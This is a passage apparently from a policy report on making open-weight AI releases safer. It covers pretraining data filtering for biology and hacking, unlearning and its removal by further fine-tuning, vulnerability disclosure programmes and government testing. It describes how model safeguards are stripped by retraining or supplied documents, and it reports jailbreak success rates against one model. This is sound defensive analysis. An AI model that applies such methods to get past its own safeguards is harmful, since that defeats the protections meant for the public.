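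Finally, the developer measures how much ability the model has lost, both in the dangerous subject and in others. This requires an unfiltered version for comparison, and training two versions of a large model is expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter did not work, and may have to pay to train the model again.

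A model can also score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

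The models in the study each had 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though not as low as models with the best defences that developers can add after pretraining.

The difference was bigger when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The defences added after pretraining, mainly circuit breaking, lasted less than a tenth as long. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic.

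| What someone does with the model | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains it further on the hazardous subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Trains it further on harmless, unrelated text | Unaffected | Quickly fails |
| Gives it a document containing the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Combines further training with such a document | Fails | Fails |

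The second row matters for honest users because a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes could accidentally undo circuit breaking and then pass on a less safe model. Filtering leaves no suppressed knowledge for such training to bring back.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology when they tested 53 school, university and professional subjects, reading comprehension and common sense. But Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say that the filter removed many harmless documents. A virology student would be more likely than a lawyer to notice any resulting loss of ability.

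The most serious limitation, shown in the third row, is that a filtered model can still read and use the facts it lacks when they are supplied with the question. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it was also given the relevant summary. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore recover much of what the filter kept out.

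O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model adds little. I doubt this settles the question, because a novice may not know what to search for or which of two papers to believe. Casper and colleagues note that experts search their own fields better than other people do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model without the dangerous knowledge would be less useful to an attacker, even with a browser, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

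The study also tested filtering under fairly favourable conditions. The list of key terms, the questions and the text used to restore the knowledge all came from the same WMDP project, so the study tested the filter on the subject it was built for. Larger models learn more from each document, and nobody knows whether they need stricter filtering. OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, where roughly halving a few biological datasets made no noticeable difference. This is a much weaker measure than removing every flagged document, but developers publish too little about their filters for a proper comparison.

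### Suppressing a skill after training

A developer can try to remove a skill from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, a process researchers call unlearning. Tamper-resistant training aims to make the unlearning, or the model's refusals, survive further training by others. Both would be useful because they cost far less than repeating pretraining.

Defences that remove dangerous abilities before release have not lasted long so far. Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed other teams' attempts to break such defences and found that the best lasted around several hundred training steps, while many failed within dozens. The UK AI Security Institute similarly estimates that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to break them. When a method lasts longer, the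 model tends to lose general knowledge and write less fluently.

The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the researchers who developed the defence, so it deserves some of the same suspicion. But they have published their models and code, so others can try stronger attacks.

Another idea is to teach the model false information about a dangerous subject, so that a user who gets past its refusals receives wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding papers rewritten to be incorrect to mid-training. This did not work better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

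The AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers have rated about a dozen ways of managing open models, from watermarks to customer checks, though they describe the ratings as best guesses. They consider data filtering and audits with full access to the model the two most important, because filtering reduces the risk of a release and audits measure it.

Much of the apparent broad agreement in favour of filtering comes from the same people. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien led *Deep Ignorance* and are the first two names on the survey of open problems. The institute also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. It also cites Anthropic's finding that filtering pretraining data reduced harmful abilities and kept useful ones.

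### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model and a different danger, hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but Moonshot presumably chose to include the security tasks.

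Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
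| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the filtering | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Released model | 81.0% | 19.0% |

The model now fails to exploit roughly one in five flaws, up from one in ten. This doubles its failure rate but lowers its success rate by only about a tenth, and which figure better describes the change depends on the attacker. The doubled failure rate matters to someone who needs to break into one particular system, while someone who can choose among hundreds of flaws will hardly notice the difference.

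Users could also make up the difference by running the model more times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. The true figure is probably lower, because the model will fail some tasks every time. But extra attempts on a private machine take only computing time.

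The Indian Express reports that the downloadable K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, on the same test. So the filtering reduced the gain in hacking ability but did not eliminate it. Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months, which fits its aim of not extending the frontier.

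This was only a partial test of filtering against hacking. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with more post-training, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning. A developer that did the same with hacking material might get a larger reduction, but would have to decide before the most expensive part of training.

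Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the two scores. Independent researchers can test the published weights, but they would also need the unfiltered version to measure the effect of the filtering. The nearest independent evidence is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the predecessor, K3. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

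Repeating that exercise with K3.1 Pro would show whether it gets further than K3 despite the filtering. Even K3's result did not reassure the British institute, which warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing hacking abilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent tried to separate attack from defence within the security data. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards, which document a model's tests and risks, "in the coming days". The company says it left out three kinds of material, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*:

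- exploit development, which means turning a flaw into a working attack
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates
- penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission

Hy4 was trained on material about finding and fixing software flaws. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, Tencent's own staff found no significant cyberattack concerns in the areas they tested. In biology, they found that Hy4 had substantial knowledge but was worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments.

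*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the model can now also interpret images. The model therefore lacks one of the limits that made gpt-oss less useful in a laboratory.

These findings are much harder to interpret than Moonshot's. UA.News and The Straits Times give no scores and no comparison with an unfiltered version. The filtering may have worked, or Hy4 may never have been good at hacking, or the tests may have been too easy. Neither article mentions whether the testers removed the refusals first. If they did not, "no significant concerns" may only mean that the model refused.

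Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for an earlier version of the model, describes training data built around the work of the company's own specialists, including security experts. Their work may have been entirely defensive. But if Tencent introduced the restrictions only for the final model, anyone who wants the material missing from it can start from the preview.

As with K3.1 Pro, no outside group appears to have tested what the filtering did to Hy4.

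### Can hacking be separated from programming?

Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Writing the exploit then requires understanding how the program handles its data and doing a lot of testing and correcting, which good programmers do routinely. A model trained to program well will therefore learn some of these skills even if its training data contains no hacking manuals.

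OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this view. The model often failed at hacking because it wasted time, misused its tools or gave up too early. Any developer will try to fix those faults for ordinary customers, and fixing them should also make the model better at hacking.

But the two skills are partly separable, since a model can be excellent at general programming and still be clearly behind at exploiting flaws. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks at the command line, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser, Astra is far ahead. The comparison is rough, because Maier notes that Moonshot's figures for rival models come from a mixture of sources and test conditions.

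Moonshot's experiment can't show where the remaining 81% came from. It may have come from K3's pretraining, general programming skill, or security material that the filter missed. A small study modeled on *Deep Ignorance* could distinguish these by training two models from scratch on the same programming data and leaving the security material out of one. If the model trained without it still learned to hack nearly as well, filtering would be of little use against cyberattacks, even from the start of pretraining.

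Casper and colleagues list removing dangerous abilities before release as an open question, because attack and defence need such closely connected skills. They also don't know how often a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material.

### Why biology may be different

Filtering is more likely to work in biology because the hazardous knowledge is concentrated in a fairly recognisable body of scientific writing, and a model can be good at law, translation or programming without it. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has not produced durable safeguards when researchers targeted a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as toxic language.

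A model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in hacking than in laboratory work. When an exploit fails, the computer returns an error within seconds, and the model can try again as often as the attacker likes. A failed laboratory procedure may take days and leave no clear sign of what went wrong. The model can't repeat the experiment itself, so it depends more on what it already knows or can look up.

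That last possibility is the weak point, because *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, which is what a search tool can most easily supply. The paper did not test the practical judgement needed to rescue a failing experiment, where gpt-oss was weakest and where a biological attack may be more likely to fail. A list of English key terms would also miss papers in most of the languages found in web text.

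### Putting the skill back

Enough further training and data can undo any safeguard in a downloaded model, as Casper and colleagues accept. The practical aim is to make removal too much trouble, so the effort it takes matters more than whether it is possible.

In *Deep Ignorance*, each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The models resisted these attempts, which is encouraging, but even a poor attacker could afford to continue for much longer, and the study doesn't show how long the resistance would last.

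Gathering the training material may be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues already had thousands of suitable documents, from a dataset that its owners share only with registered researchers. A real attacker would have to find the material and know enough biology to choose well. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. It is probably a bigger obstacle in biology than in hacking, where vulnerability reports, practice puzzles and working exploits are easy to find online.

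Few attackers would bother to retrain K3.1 Pro. Retraining such a large model takes a lot of hardware, and they could instead make more attempts or download DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which did better on the same test. Like delay, filtering protects people only until a comparable unfiltered model is available.

The cost per attacker can also be misleading, because once one person has paid to retrain the model and published it, others can use it without paying that cost again. That person may be a legitimate user, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. According to Infobae, the South China Morning Post raised a similar doubt about whether the Chinese companies' approach will last. Xiaojian Li, who founded Fangcun AI, still considers removing offensive material a good balance between cost and effectiveness for open models, though he says no current method removes the risk completely.

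Moonshot could quite easily measure how much training it would take to restore the skill. It has the data it removed, so it could train the released model on that data until the model regained the 9.5 points. This would be a form of worst-case fine-tuning test, and a better measure of the filtering's value than the 9.5 points, because the filtering would have achieved very little if an hour of training could undo it.

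### What defenders lose

Tencent's list of excluded material includes skills that defenders use every day. Analysts reverse-engineer malware to find out what it does. Penetration testers exploit a flaw to prove it is real, because busy software teams often ignore warnings without proof. A security team that runs Hy4 on its own machines will presumably get less help with both tasks.

Removing dangerous abilities also weakens one of the best arguments for publishing weights. Moonshot says open models help more organisations check their own software, especially old systems that get little attention. Some organisations can't send their code to an outside company, and hosted models may refuse their requests, as Hugging Face found while investigating its break-in. These organisations would gain most from a downloadable model that is good at security work.

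The loss may be smaller than it looks. According to Infobae, Bloomberg reports that the latest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attack but better at detecting software flaws. That would be a good trade if true, although attackers also have to detect a flaw before they can use it. To show that the trade was worthwhile, a developer could publish attack and defence scores for both the filtered and unfiltered versions. Moonshot's 9.5-point figure covers only attack. If the filter reduced defensive ability just as much, it made the model weaker overall but no safer relative to its ability.

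A developer could also publish the filtered weights and host a more capable version for vetted defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, in which a hosted model would use a restricted database only when answering a trusted user. The developer can then revoke access to the dangerous knowledge for anyone who misuses it. But this doesn't help defenders who must keep everything on their own machines, and the developer would have to pay for two versions and decide whom to trust.

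## Warning defenders and governments before release

Even after data filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit four out of five of the flaws Moonshot tested it on. A developer planning to release such a model can still give advance notice by telling software makers, other affected organisations or governments what is coming while they have time to act. AI companies have taken most of their methods for this from software security.

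### One flaw, one deadline

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on many web servers. If she publishes it immediately, attackers can use it before a fix exists. If she tells only the program's maintainers, they may put off the repair for years.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise. The researcher reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and gives them a deadline to patch it. The flaw stays under embargo until then. When the deadline passes, she publishes the details even if there is no patch, so that users can at least protect themselves in other ways.

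The disclosure deadline is conventionally 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, also gives 90 days and adds 30 for users to install a patch that arrives in time. Since July 2025, it has also named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). Openwall's security mailing lists, where open-source maintainers share reports, allow embargoes of at most 14 days, according to Dahlman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

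### When a model does the searching

An AI company that uses a model to find security flaws can follow the same steps of reporting privately, setting a deadline and waiting before publishing details. OpenAI adopted a policy for this in June 2025 because it expected the practice to become necessary as AI systems improved, according to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025).

The embargo fits less well because it protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and another model may find the same flaw a week later. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, started the Openwall discussion in April 2026. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such reports (Stanley, 2026). He also worried that AI services train on what people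 type into them, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret patch might make the flaw easier for another user to find. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, seemed to agree with him about embargoes.

A model also produces far more reports than a person can, and many may be wrong. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes an earlier search by researchers at Berkeley in which AI tools caused 759 crashes in 60 projects. Checking the crashes by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. Newer models are more accurate, but someone still has to check their reports. Stanley described his projects' procedures as "bursting at the seams".

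Open weights add another difficulty because the developer plans to release the model that found the flaws. Keeping the flaws secret during an embargo gives attackers no help, but if the developer publishes the weights before the embargo ends, attackers can use the model to repeat the search.

Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day target for publishing details with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large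 batch of reports.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks' notice

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and offered it as a hosted model. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners received access in controlled environments. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

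By then Z.AI and several Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Z.AI opened a public ledger to track them. When noze looked at it on 18 August, the ledger listed 53 flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo. The security firm Clouditera had submitted 56% of them, and most of the rest came from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firm NSFOCUS.

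Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI alerted organisations to flaws before it released the weights later in August, but how much warning each organisation got is less clear. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* describes the company as still notifying projects when it announced the model, so some may have had two weeks or less, while others may have heard much earlier. The ledger's totals show how many flaws were public, but not how many had a patch when the weights came out.

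Two weeks' warning gives defenders very little time. Anthropic found that serious flaws reported by its own model took two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the patch. If a maintainer received a report on 14 August, the customary 90-day embargo would last until 12 November. For about the last eleven weeks of that embargo, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for the same flaw.

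Z.AI could have avoided this overlap by holding the weights until maintainers had patched the most serious findings, or at least until the embargoes on those findings had ended. That would have delayed the release further, and another developer might have released a similar model in the meantime. Z.AI still did more than most developers of open models, who have generally published weights without warning anyone about particular flaws.

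### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start and did not publish any weights. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The Cloud Security Alliance counts twelve major technology partners at the launch. According to Tech Brew, about 50 organisations, including technology and financial companies and the Pentagon, were soon using the model.

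In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic if compromised, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

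Anthropic's partners at first had to keep their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that critics said this left smaller organisations exposed. Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for confidentiality. In May it changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure norms (Quartz, 2026).

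Anthropic uses Claude to scan open-source software and list possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but changing a single word in the details would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can check that it has not rewritten them. A developer preparing to release weights could use the same method to prove what it knew before the release.

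The table covers only the open-source work. Its figures come from Anthropic's May update, the Cloud Security Alliance, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and Anthropic's dashboard (2026), as updated on 2 November.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share of reported flaws patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
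| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Late August | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The number of patches kept rising, but the share of reported flaws that were patched fell after August because Anthropic more than doubled its reports. By November it had sent 3,225 reports without an outside check. The security firms had confirmed another 6,009 findings as valid, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. Anthropic blames the backlog on a lack of people to review and report the flaws.

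These counts are less exact than they look. Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own ledger. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

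Anthropic has since corrected three of its totals, which fell in November after the company found that many reported flaws were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Its 94.2% "true positive" rate still includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security). Withholding them is reasonable because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders can't check the total until the embargoes end.

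The programme seems to have worked much better for organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it than for open-source maintainers. Anthropic says the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to deal with a report from a stranger before they can fix a flaw.

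In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 appeared in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its judgement of a rival's model should be read with some caution. If Anthropic is right, defenders had less than five months before the weights came out. Two months after the release, Anthropic knew of no patch for seven out of eight flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic admits that it misses patches that maintainers release quietly, but the backlog is plainly large.

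### The encryption warning of December 2026

In early December the worry was a weakness in encryption, which has no single maintainer. Several widely used methods, including RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. Researchers have long expected quantum computers to solve them one day, so the US standards body NIST finalised replacements in 2024, known as post-quantum cryptography. AI companies then told the American government that they had found weaknesses in current encryption. According to press reports, events went roughly like this:

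- Some weeks before the public warning, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays this from unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed it.
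- On 30 November Anthropic published a different cryptographic finding, which outside experts agreed had little practical effect.
- On 2 December the NSA warned of "a significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. A second statement, which the NSA issued with the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, denied that there was "an immediate and widespread threat".
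- Late that night eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations everywhere to switch as soon as possible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar call.

The government and the companies held back almost everything else. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official would not name the companies that had made the discoveries. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. When asked what was affected, he replied that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*.

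A 90-day deadline would make little sense here. The replacement already exists, but organisations have to find everywhere they use the old methods, and US agencies had until 2035 to finish the move, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Delay also does harm before anyone can break the encryption, because thieves can copy data now and decrypt it later. Organisations don't need to know the weakness to start replacing the old methods, so a warning without details is still useful.

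It is harder to know how much to spend on post-quantum cryptography. The official statements conflicted, and a hospital's technical staff could not tell whether to drop other work that month or plan for the next five years. Anthropic's published finding added to the confusion because it concerned the post-quantum cryptography that the companies were recommending, although Anthropic said the finding had no practical consequences for current systems. The government could have reduced the uncertainty without revealing the mathematics, for example by saying which systems to replace first and when it would next update its assessment.

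### Testing by government institutes

A developer can also give a government the model itself before release. In 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before they become public. Participation is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

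Agencies have used such access to test their own defences. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The NSA declined to comment. An official who spoke to the Associated Press confirmed only that the model had found vulnerabilities.

Institutes can also run tests that a developer can't. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), builds some of its own test problems so that they can't have appeared in a model's training data. On one such set of software tasks, CAISI found Z.AI's earlier model, GLM-5.2, significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. The British institute tests models on two simulated network attacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

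Under a voluntary framework, a bad result delays a release only if the developer agrees. In June the US government restricted two models by order, but after they had been released. It told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The company thought the order was unwarranted, and more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The order worked only because Anthropic hosted the models.

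Open-weight models therefore need testing before release more than hosted ones do, but much of the published government testing has come after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the weights were out. The partners whose findings appear in Z.AI's ledger are mainly Chinese firms and university laboratories, and noze's account of it mentions no foreign government. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is a partial exception, but Moonshot was already hosting K3, and an institute can test a hosted model without a special arrangement with its developer. None of these cases shows that a Chinese developer has let a foreign institute delay a release.

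### Who hears first, and who can use the warning

Advance notice lets a Glasswing partner repair its products while its smaller competitors don't know what to look for. Anthropic defends this by saying that many other organisations run the partners' software, so repairing it protects people who never had access. That is a good argument for including companies that maintain widely shared software, but a weaker one for including a bank that mostly repairs its own systems. The new terms introduced in May permit partners to share what they find, but outsiders benefit only if partners choose to do so.

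Giving more organisations access or warnings helps more defenders but makes a leak more likely, and hundreds of organisations now have Mythos Preview or hear of its findings. Attackers can learn where to look from even a vague warning. Schneier had mixed feelings about Project Zero's early announcements, and Prince's post narrowed the encryption problem to two families of methods. Attackers can learn more from a patch, by comparing the old and new code. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks, so the time between a patch's release and its installation has become more dangerous. Anthropic's 30-day wait before publishing technical details helps only against attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch.

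Small maintainers have the opposite problem: they receive too many warnings. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had to examine all five, and Garrity notes that he confirmed one. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair, a maintainer working alone needs 20 weeks to repair ten, which exceeds both the old 90-day limit and the new 30-day one.

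Anthropic promises to agree with maintainers on a pace for reporting flaws. This avoids overwhelming them, but anyone who independently finds a flaw still waiting in Anthropic's queue can exploit it. Giving maintainers more help would shorten the wait without overwhelming them. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can and has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. A developer that profits from releasing a model could reasonably be expected to pay for some of the repairs its release makes urgent.

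Governments have their own interests in being warned first. The NSA protects American systems and also spies on foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders elsewhere would like. Allies can also be made to wait. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to a report relayed by Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

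A government might defend this order for a hosted model, because the developer can keep the model closed until the allies have caught up. Open weights reach every country on the same day, so any government or maintainer not warned before then has to start repairs when attackers already have the model.

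## Publishing test results, safeguard failures and misuse

Most people who have to deal with a new open model get no private warning, so they rely on the documents the developer publishes with the weights and on what outsiders find later. A hospital reads those documents to decide whether to install the model, and a security team reads them to work out what attackers could do with it.

### What a reader needs to know

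Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests. This helps a hospital that will run the model unmodified. A security team learns almost nothing from it, because attackers will remove the refusals first. The team needs the model's score on hacking tasks with its refusals removed, and other models' scores on the same tasks. A score of 60% is little cause for alarm if attackers can already download a model that scores 58%, but it is a big jump if the best open model scores 20%.

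Readers also need to know who ran the tests, who chose them and when. DeepSeek's technical report presented its V4 model as competitive with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI, an American institute within NIST, committed to a list of benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them by their results. According to NIST, V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a set of hacking tasks. DeepSeek may not have hidden anything, but a developer that chooses its own tests can pick ones that make its model look capable or safe.

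The developer should also say how uncertain the results are and why it approved the release. An outsider who accepts every score may still think the developer compared its model with the wrong models, but can only challenge that comparison if the developer publishes its reasons.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers part of this by promising a model card with every general-purpose model and, where appropriate, a technical report. At a minimum, these documents will give basic facts such as the version, release date, size, licence, intended use and known limitations. They will also describe the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it. DeepSeek will confirm that it assessed the model for safety under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give its reasons for release.

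The table sets this list beside what OpenAI published about gpt-oss.

| What a reader needs | DeepSeek's list | OpenAI on gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer tested | Model version and risk areas | Biology and hacking, with human baselines for much of the biology |
| Safeguards on or off | Not on the list | Both |
| Who did the testing | Summary includes outside evaluations | OpenAI, with four further tests by SecureBio |
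| Comparison models | Not on the list | o3 and several open models |
| Uncertainty | Known limitations only | A warning that hacking scores are probably lower bounds |
| Reasons for release | Conclusions and reasons | Below the High level, without the thresholds |

DeepSeek could fill its gaps with little extra work. Its policy already has staff test models being considered for download without service safeguards, compare them with other models and record the uncertainty, so the company would only have to publish what it has written down. The list is a minimum, and future cards may already include these things. The cards should also specify which form of access the reasons apply to. Exame quotes DeepSeek as saying that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what conditions.

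DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August 2026, nearly four months before it made these promises. The copy of the model card on FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page opens with the model's improved ability to act through software. A benchmark table then compares its abilities with those of seven named models, including DeepSeek's own earlier versions and Claude Opus 4.8. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that by mid-September no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model.

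Companies that host someone else's open model often write their own model cards. NVIDIA (2026) lists the licence, uses and release dates for V4-Pro-0813, notes that another company built the model, and links to DeepSeek's card. Customers have to follow that link to find anything DeepSeek says about risk. If DeepSeek later adds a warning, a host that copied the earlier card may never pass it on.

### How often developers publish results

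SemiAnalysis has made the broadest count so far. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It matched a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those results were out by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with a general statement about safety but no result.

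The figure is low partly because of how the researchers counted. Arab48, an Arabic news site, reports that they collected 741 models meant for products and 116 meant for research, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted numerical results or substantive findings on matters such as harmful replies, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities, but not claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. They also did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions. A developer that publishes safety results for its largest model and also releases five smaller ones without results would therefore score one out of six.

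This is a fair way to count what a reader can verify about each model, but a weaker measure of neglected danger, because the largest model in a family is usually the most capable. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their percentages, since the companies name and number their versions differently. It also warns against treating a lack of published results as proof that nobody ran a test. The Indian Express adds that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

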